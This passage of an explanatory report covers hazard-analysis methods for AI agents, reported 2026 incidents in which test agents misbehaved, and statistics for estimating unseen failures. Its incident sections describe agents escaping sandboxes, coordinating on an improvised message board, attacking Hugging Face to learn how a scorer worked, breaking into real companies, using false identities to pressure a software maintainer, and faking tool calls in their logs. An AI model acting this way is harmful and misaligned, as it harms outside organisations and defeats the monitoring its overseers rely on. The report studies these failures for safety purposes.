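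They turned this into two formal rules, one to keep private details out of such emails and another to ensure that every attendee is told about a change. A program then searched every sequence of steps, up to a fixed length, in a simplified model of the agent. It quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. The real agent would be equally safe only if the model matched it and all private data were labeled correctly.

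Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined a larger system, an AI company's internal research agent that might try to send out the company's secrets. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for this agent, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius named six possible losses, then followed one of them through four unsafe commands and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit:

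- The security team discovers a leak but delays the shutdown, because it lacks the authority to overrule managers who want the research finished.
- A command to reset the agent's memory does not fully work, and nobody has built a check that would reveal this.
- The agent persuades the human auditor to accept work that should have looked suspicious.

A list of model failures would probably have left out the security team's lack of authority. But Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic procedure might have found the same causes. He also worked from a published description rather than a real company's system.

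STPA need not take much engineering time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and correcting these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Conditions behind the failures

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, starts from risk factors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely but are not failures themselves. Prevention controls act before a failure, and recovery controls limit its consequences once it has begun.

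One analysis describes ten risk factors for agents that all belong to one organisation. It adds nine for agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and six for open environments, where no central authority sets the rules. The factors accumulate, so agents on the open internet may be subject to all 25.

Agents act faster than people can review their work. The fault tree for the hotel-software agent gave the engineer a 20% chance of approving a harmful change. If the agent goes from five changes a day to sixty, her chance of missing one will probably rise. The possible failure modes would be the same as before, so a plain list of them would not show the added risk.

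Organisations can also use the same terms differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The order is for 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Both agents use the agreed form correctly, so testing either one alone would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

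Reid and colleagues listed only the factors they considered most important and best supported by evidence. They also left out failures that involve a single agent, such as the dental practice's deleted backup.

### Which procedure finds more?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment with 21 students in three groups of seven. The groups analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. Each group used a different procedure on each system, so every procedure was used once on every system. The researchers counted the safety requirements the groups wrote down rather than the hazards they found.

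| Procedure | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 |

These are averages over the three systems. STPA produced significantly more requirements than either other method. It took longer, but its share of requirements per minute was still about 10% higher than FMEA's. The groups had two hours for each analysis, so those using STPA may have run out of time.

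Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which usually means the share found of everything there is to find. But they divided by the requirements that the groups had reported, and the three shares add up to 100%. The figures therefore don't show how many requirements no group found. The experiment also consisted of only nine analyses, by people with little experience of the procedures.

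Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results. So the evidence for STPA's advantage is fairly weak, and neither comparison involved an AI agent.

### Where general-purpose agents cause trouble

FMEA requires the analyst to know what each part is for. The release tool at the hotel-software company has one function, but the model's task depends on the next email. It may have to translate a complaint, repair a database or negotiate a refund, and it could fail differently at each. Doshi and colleagues limited their work to agents with a single task because, they argue, it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope.

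The control structure can also change after the analyst has drawn it. An analyst might work through the 24 questions for six commands (6 × 4) in a day or two, but the agent might then install a translation service it found online or begin corresponding with a hotel's own agent. Reid and colleagues call it "dynamic substrate extension" when a running agent gains channels or tools that nobody considered at the design stage. Mylius argues that a diagram makes updates easier because the analyst can see which commands a change affects, but this helps only if someone tells the analyst about the new tool, preferably before the agent uses it.

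Reid and colleagues report that conventional risk assessment requires a full account of what a system will do before anyone approves it. Nobody can write one for a general-purpose agent, so many agents never get past the experimental stage unless the company restricts what they may do.

All of these procedures also depend on the analyst's imagination. In STPA, the analyst asks how "release the change" could do harm, but an analyst who had never heard of planted commands might think only of programming mistakes. Mylius assumed that an earlier exercise had produced 18 hazards and concentrated on one of them, so he did not use STPA to discover hazards. A more capable agent is more likely to find a route to its goal that the analyst would not have thought of.

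Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis, since STPA breaks it into small, well-defined tasks. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to AI tools for safety analysis and found hazards that included unlogged calls to the model, reports released with known errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The hotel-software agent can edit the company's code and any description stored with it, so the engineer should keep the copy used for the analysis somewhere the agent cannot reach.

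## Were the agent failures of 2026 foreseen?

In the two weeks from 21 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations or people on the internet. All three had been testing how well agents could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Researchers had already named the kinds of behaviour involved, but much about the form they took was new, and the people running the tests did not expect anything so severe.

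### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems. OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with the internet or with one another, but it let them install software through a shared service on its network. From 8 July, agents used that service to leave each other messages. They also reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the service that its makers had not known about.

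OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents then found login credentials on the internet for users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

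OpenAI then opened its records to two people from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

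Most of the trouble began with tasks that the agents could not do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many may have had no solution, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that its agents still rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

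Within hours of finding one another, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and submitting that flag would have earned them a pass. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and assumed that a scorer would check their logs and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved anyone's score. The episode was a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

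The agents also organised themselves. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task so that the group could learn about the scorer. Some agents wrote that the hacking was unethical and left, but Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began soon took part. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

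### The tests at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, so the models did not have to break out of anything to get online.

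Three different models were involved, and they behaved differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- **Opus 4.7** had an invented target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs, it broke into the real company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real in all four runs, but it did not stop in any of them.
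- **Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Early in the run, its reasoning correctly noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

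Anthropic considers these incidents closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than of the model. That is fair for the open connection, which people left in place, but less convincing for the four runs that continued against a company the model had identified as real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour. The earliest incidents date from April. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

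OpenAI had a similar case at Irregular, where the agent also had internet access by mistake, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access to measure what a human attacker could achieve with them. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

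The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. It says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being watchful. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

AISI's case partly resembles OpenAI's impossible tasks, because in some runs a faulty prompt made it look as if there was no solution within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so hard tasks are only part of the explanation.

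### How much the test conditions explain

All of these incidents came from tests of hacking skill in which the testers had deliberately removed safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation, analysed the three disclosures in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) and identified three conditions that the incidents shared: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and some route to the internet existed.

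These conditions strongly affected how the agents behaved. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. The agents in July are therefore a poor guide to how a customer's agent would behave. AISI similarly warns that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

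However, Anthropic's models still had their normal safety training. AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people because it had not been clear that models with this training needed the instruction. The incidents are fairly good evidence that the training was not enough without the filters. Transformer adds that agents in ordinary use do have internet access, and that some customers and employees can use models without the filters.

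### What people had written beforehand

A forecast may be right about the kind of failure but wrong about its form or severity. In the dental practice example, an engineer might have foreseen that a disk-cleaning agent could delete needed data, but not that it would delete the only backup, in a folder called old_2025, or that every patient's records would be lost.

Forecasters predicted the kinds of failure well. Reward hacking is at least a decade old. OpenAI illustrates it with a boat-racing game in which an agent kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* listed behaviours that would suggest people were losing control of an AI system, including the pursuit of unintended goals, deception, manipulation and the acquisition of resources without permission. METR's *June 2026 progress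 report* (2026) was more concrete. It gave examples of overreach, such as breaking out of sandboxes and using exploits to get onto the internet, and of deception, such as erasing evidence.

| Case | Kind: had anyone named it? | Form: had anyone described it? | Severity: did the testers expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes. METR named sandbox escapes and the use of exploits to reach the internet | In part. OpenAI staff had seen agents exchange messages in May, but on a much smaller scale | No. On-call staff saw early signs on 27 June and let the test continue |
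| Anthropic | Yes. The Institute for Security and Technology named the acquisition of resources without permission | In part. An open connection is a familiar mistake, but here the model's instructions also denied that it existed | Apparently not. Anthropic says it must change how it models the threat from such tests |
| AISI | Yes. The Institute for Security and Technology named deception and manipulation | In part. Deception was a known risk, but AISI had never seen an agent use social engineering on real people | No. AISI says so directly |

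METR and the institute mostly named things that a single agent might do. Other researchers, including Cemri and colleagues for the MAST catalogue, had studied groups of agents, but developers had put those agents together on purpose. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and were not supposed to know the others existed.

The best warning of the form the July attack would take came from OpenAI's own network. On 12 May, according to the company's technical report, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note on the shared service asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own. By 26 May, agents had used the service to get onto the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden access. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as an improvised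 message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI says that the people who led the repair of the service in early July, after an outage, did not know about the message board or its significance. But some employees had already seen a small version of the failure, so nobody had to predict it from nothing. They lacked a reason to think that notes about a missing file could lead to an attack on another company. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

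### Expected or unprecedented?

The title of the institute's August analysis, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, strongly suggests that the institute considered the failures foreseen. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) said that the security and AI safety communities already knew such threats were possible. But OpenAI's spokesperson called the July breach "an unprecedented incident" in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and AISI wrote that its agents' actions "were to an extent and severity we did not anticipate".

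The institute and AISI can both be right, because the institute was mainly writing about the kind of behaviour and AISI about how far it went. But the institute's claim is weaker than it sounds, because almost any serious failure by an agent will involve deception, manipulation or the use of something without permission. A list with these entries is hard to prove wrong, as are the broadest catalogues of failures.

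The institute also ranks incidents on a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. It puts the summer's events at Level 2, so in one sense it had foreseen something worse than what happened. But testers cannot use the scale to predict what level of incident a particular model will cause next month. Even the ranking is open to argument. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in production, and the institute counts these events because they reached other people's live systems, although each began in a test. In the same analysis, it lists the way agents collaborated among the questions still unanswered.

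The testers' actions are better evidence of what they expected. AISI exists to look for dangerous behaviour and certainly knew that models could deceive, but it did not anticipate that its agents would use their internet access to target real people. It gave them open access so that they could download tools, without monitoring designed to watch them as they ran. It had accepted that trade-off for earlier models and did not revisit it quickly enough.

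Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, found the same gap in her own thinking. When the investigation started, OpenAI had already announced that its models had escaped and broken into another company. She therefore knew the kind of failure and roughly how it had ended. She later described five things that she had nevertheless got very wrong:

- She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, or one agent with several helpers, rather than 1,200 agents.
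- She had thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might refer to something minor, such as agents occasionally seeing one another's files.
- She had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, when most of them wanted to know how to fool the scorer.
- She had not expected agents to give up their own chances to help the group.
- She had not expected agents to make such efforts to falsify their own logs.

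Few people were better placed to guess than Cotra, yet her list suggests that even someone who knows the kind of failure and the victim cannot easily work out the rest. But the list only records how much the details of a known event surprised her, so it doesn't show what she would have predicted in June.

At the end of August, she also made her own forecast that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Unlike a list of behaviours to watch for, this forecast has a date, so people can start checking it in early 2027.

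### Faked entries in the logs

METR's public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, can be used to test an earlier statement about log tampering. In June 2026, the list contained 44 cases in which an agent had clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent had both exceeded its bounds and hidden something. In five, it had taken steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But METR wrote that none of the agents had taken effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence in their logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

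In August, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 7% of the transcripts they studied contained faked tool calls. A transcript is the log of one agent's reasoning and actions, and a tool call is a command that the harness runs on the model's behalf. In a faked call, the transcript shows one command while the computer runs another. For example, one agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed the output "SPOOFTEST".

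The June and August findings are about different acts, so the later one does not refute the earlier one. METR had written about erasing evidence that was already recorded, while the agents in July falsified new entries as the log was being made. Many of them also wanted to remove old entries, because they had already seen a flag that they were not supposed to have. The investigators saw no attempt at this succeed by 13 July, the end of the period they studied. They could not rule out that an agent managed it later, after agents had gained more control over OpenAI's network.

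The fakes that the investigators found were also all small, obvious tests, and the steps an agent took to set them up remained visible in the transcript. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found no reasoning about fooling people. However, a person checking the agents' work would have read the same transcripts.

The figures also do not show a rise from 0% to 7%, because neither comes from a representative sample. METR gathered its 44 incidents from its own tests, companies' publications and private reports. From its own tests, it included only the 18 most interesting cases out of more than 100 solutions it considered cheating. The 7% is a share of about 1,300 transcripts from a single incident, nearly all from agents that had used the message board. Most agents never do anything like this, and a sample of ordinary runs would probably give a far lower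 figure.

METR's conclusion about monitoring has held up poorly. Routine monitoring can catch an agent only if the log is accurate, and in July agents developed a working method of falsifying logs and shared it with one another. The investigators found no sign of a large or subtle deception and think they would have seen some intermediate cases if one had occurred. But they acknowledge that a sufficiently good fake might leave no trace.

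Their count is probably too low as well. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. So the investigators left most of the reading to agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. These reading agents found 96 transcripts with clear evidence of faked calls but missed several others, including some by the agent that had started the message board. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

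### Reports from ordinary use

Less serious failures had been turning up outside tests for months. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) analysed more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems, which people had shared on the social network X as screenshots or links. The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users do not share, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. They scored the evidence in each report out of nine, kept reports with at least five points and merged duplicates, which left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

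Some of the behaviour in these reports resembles what happened in the summer. Systems had ignored direct instructions, lied to users, circumvented safeguards and pursued a goal single-mindedly in harmful ways. Some coding agents had bypassed rules meant to stop them deleting files, and their users lost important work. The dental practice's agent caused a similar loss, though it had no rule to bypass. The researchers found nothing catastrophic, but warned that such behaviour could become more strategic and dangerous.

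Incidents per month rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject seems unlikely to account for the whole increase. However, the comparison does not adjust for the number of agents in use, which was probably growing too. Reports could therefore have increased even if each agent was no more likely to misbehave.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where the three researchers work, now keeps a running count of incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. The observatory recorded more than 300 in July, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). The Hugging Face breach was in the news that month, and people who had read about it may have been more likely to notice odd behaviour and post about it.

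Eastern Eye (2026) reports that most of the people who posted this year's cases were software developers, and that the observatory believes it is missing many incidents. The observatory can count a failure only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and describes it on X. The receptionist at the dental practice would probably have done none of these things before the main disk failed. The observatory may also count cases that were not failures, since a screenshot can leave out the instruction that explains what an agent did, and a user can alter the image.

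The AI Incident Database, another public count, covers AI of every kind. It added 148 entries between May and July, according to Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that databases of this type rely heavily on the news, which favours novel or emotional stories and measurable harm such as a death. News outlets are therefore unlikely to report on an agent that quietly ignores an instruction.

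| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Agents that clearly acted against a user's intentions | Up to June 2026 | 44 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Scheming and related behaviour in transcripts on X | October 2025 to March 2026 | 698 |
| Loss of Control Observatory, in Eastern Eye | Loss-of-control incidents that people reported on X | 2026, up to about August | Over 1,600 |
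| AI Incident Database, in Atherton | New entries about AI of every kind | May to July 2026 | 148 |

These numbers can't be added together, because the periods overlap and one event may appear in several places. Because they count incidents, they are also a poor guide to how many distinct failure modes exist. Public reports are most useful for showing that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, which takes only one well-documented case.

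The companies' own records are much larger. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). Later that month, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. Some of these may be harmless or duplicates. The companies can examine only what they detect, and Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argued in December that detection had not kept pace with what the models can do.

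## What can tests say about failures not yet seen?

A review like Anthropic's, which found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, can list the failures that have already happened. Statisticians can use the same record to estimate how likely the next run is to fail in a new way and how many kinds of failure are still missing from the list. Code-breakers and ecologists developed these methods, and software testers later borrowed them. For agents on the internet, the estimates depend heavily on how the testers set up the runs and what they counted.

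### Estimating the unseen from the rare

Suppose an ecologist traps 50 beetles and sorts them into six species. She has 30 of the commonest, then 12, 4 and 2, and a single specimen of each of the last two. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that her next beetle belongs to a new species is the number of species she has seen exactly once, divided by the number of beetles:

2 / 50 = 4%

Any of the 50 beetles could have been the last one she caught. That last beetle would have been a new species only if it was one of the two single specimens, because she would already have had one like any of the other 48. The next catch should be much like the last, so the chance that it is a new species should be about 2 in 50.

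I. J. Good published the Good–Turing method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) reports that the method works much better in practice than using the observed frequencies directly, which would give every unseen species a probability of zero.

The ecologist may also want to know how many species the wood contains. Anne Chao's estimator, one of several that Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, surveys for use in software testing, also takes account of the species seen exactly twice. It squares the number seen once and divides by double the number seen twice:

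missing species ≈ 2² / (2 × 1) = 2, so the total is about 6 + 2 = 8

To see where this comes from, suppose that N rare species each turn up λ times on average in a sample of this size. Under the usual formula for rare events, the ecologist should expect these numbers:

- species missed: N × e^(−λ)
- species seen once: N × λ × e^(−λ)
- species seen twice: N × λ² × e^(−λ) / 2

Squaring the second line and dividing by twice the third gives N × e^(−λ), the number of species missed. If some species are much rarer than others, the true number missed is larger than this calculation gives. Böhme therefore treats Chao's figure as a lower bound on the total, and as an accurate estimate only if the rarest species are about equally rare.

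### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

Anthropic's six runs fall into three kinds if each incident counts as one: four break-ins at the company with the unlucky name, one booby-trapped package, and one break-in at a company that the model found by scanning. Two of the kinds occurred once, so the Good–Turing estimate for the next run is:

2 / 141,006 ≈ 1.4 in 100,000

Chao's formula would divide by zero here because no kind occurred exactly twice. A corrected version for this case multiplies the number of kinds seen once by that number minus one, then halves the result. This gives 2 × 1 / 2 = 1 missing kind, and a total of four. At face value, Anthropic has already seen three-quarters of the kinds of incident and can expect to run about 70,000 more tests before meeting a new one.

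Most of that reassurance comes from the runs without an incident. Among the six runs with one, two were each the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next *incident* will be of a new kind is 2/6, or one in three. The figure per run is low because these tests rarely led to a break-in, so it is not evidence that the list is nearly complete.

Li and colleagues also counted failures rather than runs when they checked their list of 65 failure types. One of 69 new records needed a new type, so the chance that the next published failure will need one is about 1 in 69. This estimate is based on only one such record, so the true chance could be as high as 7%.

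The results also depend on how an analyst sorts the incidents. In both kinds of break-in, the model could not reach its intended target and attacked a company it found online, so an analyst could reasonably treat them as one kind. Another analyst might count the four runs against the first company as a single discovery, because they all used the same scenario with the same unlucky name.

| How the analyst counts | Times each kind occurred | Chance that the next one is new | Estimated total kinds |
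|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, three kinds | 4, 1, 1 | 2 in 141,006 runs | 4 |
| Only runs with an incident | 4, 1, 1 | 2 in 6 incidents | 4 |
| Every run, both break-ins as one kind | 5, 1 | 1 in 141,006 runs | 2 |
| Each scenario once | 1, 1, 1 | 3 in an unknown number of scenarios | 6 |

With the two break-ins merged, Chao's formula gives no missing kinds at all. With each scenario counted once, it gives three.

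Six incidents are also too few to support predictions about a longer series of tests. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes the Good–Toulmin estimator, which predicts how many new kinds will appear in additional observations. For a second sample as large as the first, it takes the number of kinds seen once, subtracts those seen twice, adds those seen three times, subtracts those seen four times, and so on. Another 141,006 runs should therefore reveal 2 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 1 new kind, which agrees with Chao's estimate. For twice as many additional runs, the formula multiplies these terms by 2, 4, 8 and 16:

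(2 × 2) − 0 + 0 − (16 × 1) = −12 new kinds

The result is absurd, and it illustrates why ecologists, as Böhme notes, usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the original sample.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a limit on the error of the Good–Turing estimate that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds. For 141,006 independent runs and 95% confidence, the limit is about 1.35 percentage points, roughly 950 times the estimate. The actual error is probably far smaller, because the limit has to cover every possible mixture. But the limit alone cannot rule out a true chance of one in 100 when the estimate is one in 70,000.

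### The same model in a different test

AISI's hacking challenge produced incidents far more often than the tests that Anthropic reviewed:

| Test | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review | 6 of 141,006 | 0.0043% |
| AISI's challenge | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, although one model, Mythos 5, was responsible for incidents in both. Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to an organisation's live systems, while AISI also counted lesser acts, such as trying to deceive a stranger. AISI deliberately gave every agent internet access, whereas Anthropic's total covers all runs in which the model *could* have obtained it, and in many of these the model may never have had a working connection. Because of such differences, a rate from one test reveals little about the rate in the next, and the ratio doesn't show that AISI's agents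 were 1,900 times as dangerous.

Even AISI's 8.2% is an average over models with very different rates. Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. The other five models had no incidents in a combined 44 runs.

Test results also depend on the harness. In OpenAI's test, the public ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate is one run in 100 without them and one in 10,000 with them. A developer who tests the public version 300 times then has a 97% chance of seeing no incident. A customer who puts the same model in their own harness could face a rate near one in 100, which the developer's clean test would not have revealed.

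### What the estimates assume

The Good–Turing and Chao estimates assume that the runs are independent, that the system and its environment stay the same, and that somebody notices every failure. None of these assumptions held in the incidents of 2026.

Agents influenced one another's runs in both AISI's test and OpenAI's. An analyst could count the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as 700 observations of one kind of failure or as a single event. The estimates use a failure's frequency to predict how likely it is in a new run. But once one agent posts a working method where others can read it, a rare failure can become common within hours, even if the model hasn't changed.

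The models were changing as well. Anthropic's three incidents involved three different models. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more frequent. An estimate of how often this happened, made at the start of that run, would have been out of date by the end.

Testers can keep an environment fixed by simulating it, but then they measure only behaviour in the simulation. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests for fraud and leaks run jointly by government bodies from several countries. The researchers wrote tools that only imitated actions such as sending money. They sensibly accepted some loss of realism to avoid affecting the outside world. But an agent with imitation tools cannot come across a real company with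 the same name as its target, so the exercise could not have revealed that kind of failure.

Finally, people overlook failures. Anthropic found incidents from as far back as April only when it looked for them in late July. It searched 141,006 runs for models that had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. An agent that deleted something it needed to keep would not have counted, however often this happened. The estimate of four kinds therefore covers only the type of failure Anthropic was looking for.

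### Software testing as a search for species

Software testers come much closer to meeting these assumptions. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of partly random inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme proposed treating each input as a specimen and each route it takes through the code as a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) stresses that the approach does not depend on a particular programming language, environment or testing technique, so in principle an agent's runs could serve as the specimens.

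Böhme ran a popular fuzzer for a week on a library that many browsers use to read images:

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Paths seen twice | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Estimated share of paths found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

The fuzzer found no crashes all week. Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme's answer is that testing can at least put an upper limit on how likely bugs are to turn up. Any input that caused a crash would have belonged to a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash can't be higher than the chance that it belongs to a new species. After a day, the chance of a new species was about 0.8 in a million.

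The estimates were useful but not exact. The figures at 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths. By the end of the week, after nearly a billion inputs, Böhme's estimate was 5,408, of which the fuzzer had found 5,392. The earlier figure was therefore almost a fifth too high. An overestimate was possible because Chao's formula gives a lower bound only on average, and it does not allow for the way this fuzzer changes its sampling as it learns.

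The same behavior threw off a forecast of how much of the code the fuzzer would reach. After ten minutes, Böhme's method predicted that coverage would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3%, because the fuzzer had reached a new part of the program and concentrated on it. Most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point. But agents also build on what they find, and an agent that discovers an internet connection has far more left to explore than a fuzzer inside an image library.

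Even when the estimates work, they cover only what the same fuzzer could find with unlimited time. Böhme compares this to a net that cannot catch anything smaller than its mesh. If a fuzzer never produces a file above a certain size, its record contains no information about flaws that only larger files trigger.

### The cost of the next discovery

*Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) examines how much extra testing it takes to find something new, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. A tester with twice as many machines can find the same flaws in half the time, but finding more flaws in the same time may require doubling the number of machines for each additional flaw. Five new flaws would then require 2⁵ = 32 times as many machines, and ten would require 1,024 times as many.

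This is because some flaws are more likely to turn up in a test than others, and the tester finds the likely ones early. The remaining flaws are often many times rarer. In one of the programs, the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

This is an argument against developers repeating the same tests to complete the list. If customers then run the agent on 1,000 times as many tasks as the developer did, the number of tasks doubles about ten times. At one new failure per doubling, customers would find about ten failures that the tests had missed. The actual number could be quite different for an agent, because Böhme and Falk studied fuzzers, and customers do not give an agent random tasks.

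The rule also applies to a fixed method of searching. A better method can find in an hour failures that the old one would not have found in years, so it is hard to say when a search is over.

### Are there always more flaws to find?

Security specialists have argued for two decades about whether they could ever run out of vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can exploit. In 2005, Eric Rescorla reasoned that if finding and fixing vulnerabilities used up the supply, discoveries in a given version of a program should become rarer as that version aged. He found little evidence that they did.

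Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that there are always more vulnerabilities in any modern software. He relies on Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computing that rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs do. No procedure can therefore list every vulnerability in every program. Spring considers two well-known positions too optimistic. Dan Geer believed that vulnerabilities were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. Bruce Schneier thought them plentiful but unevenly spread, so that good practice could remove many of the easy ones.

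This does not quite establish his conclusion. A particular program can have a limited number of flaws even if no procedure works for all programs, and engineers have proved some programs free of particular kinds of flaw. Spring's definition of a vulnerability may be a better reason to expect more vulnerabilities. It includes anything that breaks an organisation's *implicit* security policy, so the same behaviour can be a flaw in one company and a feature in another, and new flaws can appear when a company's needs change. The dental practice's requirement to keep its only backup was also implicit.

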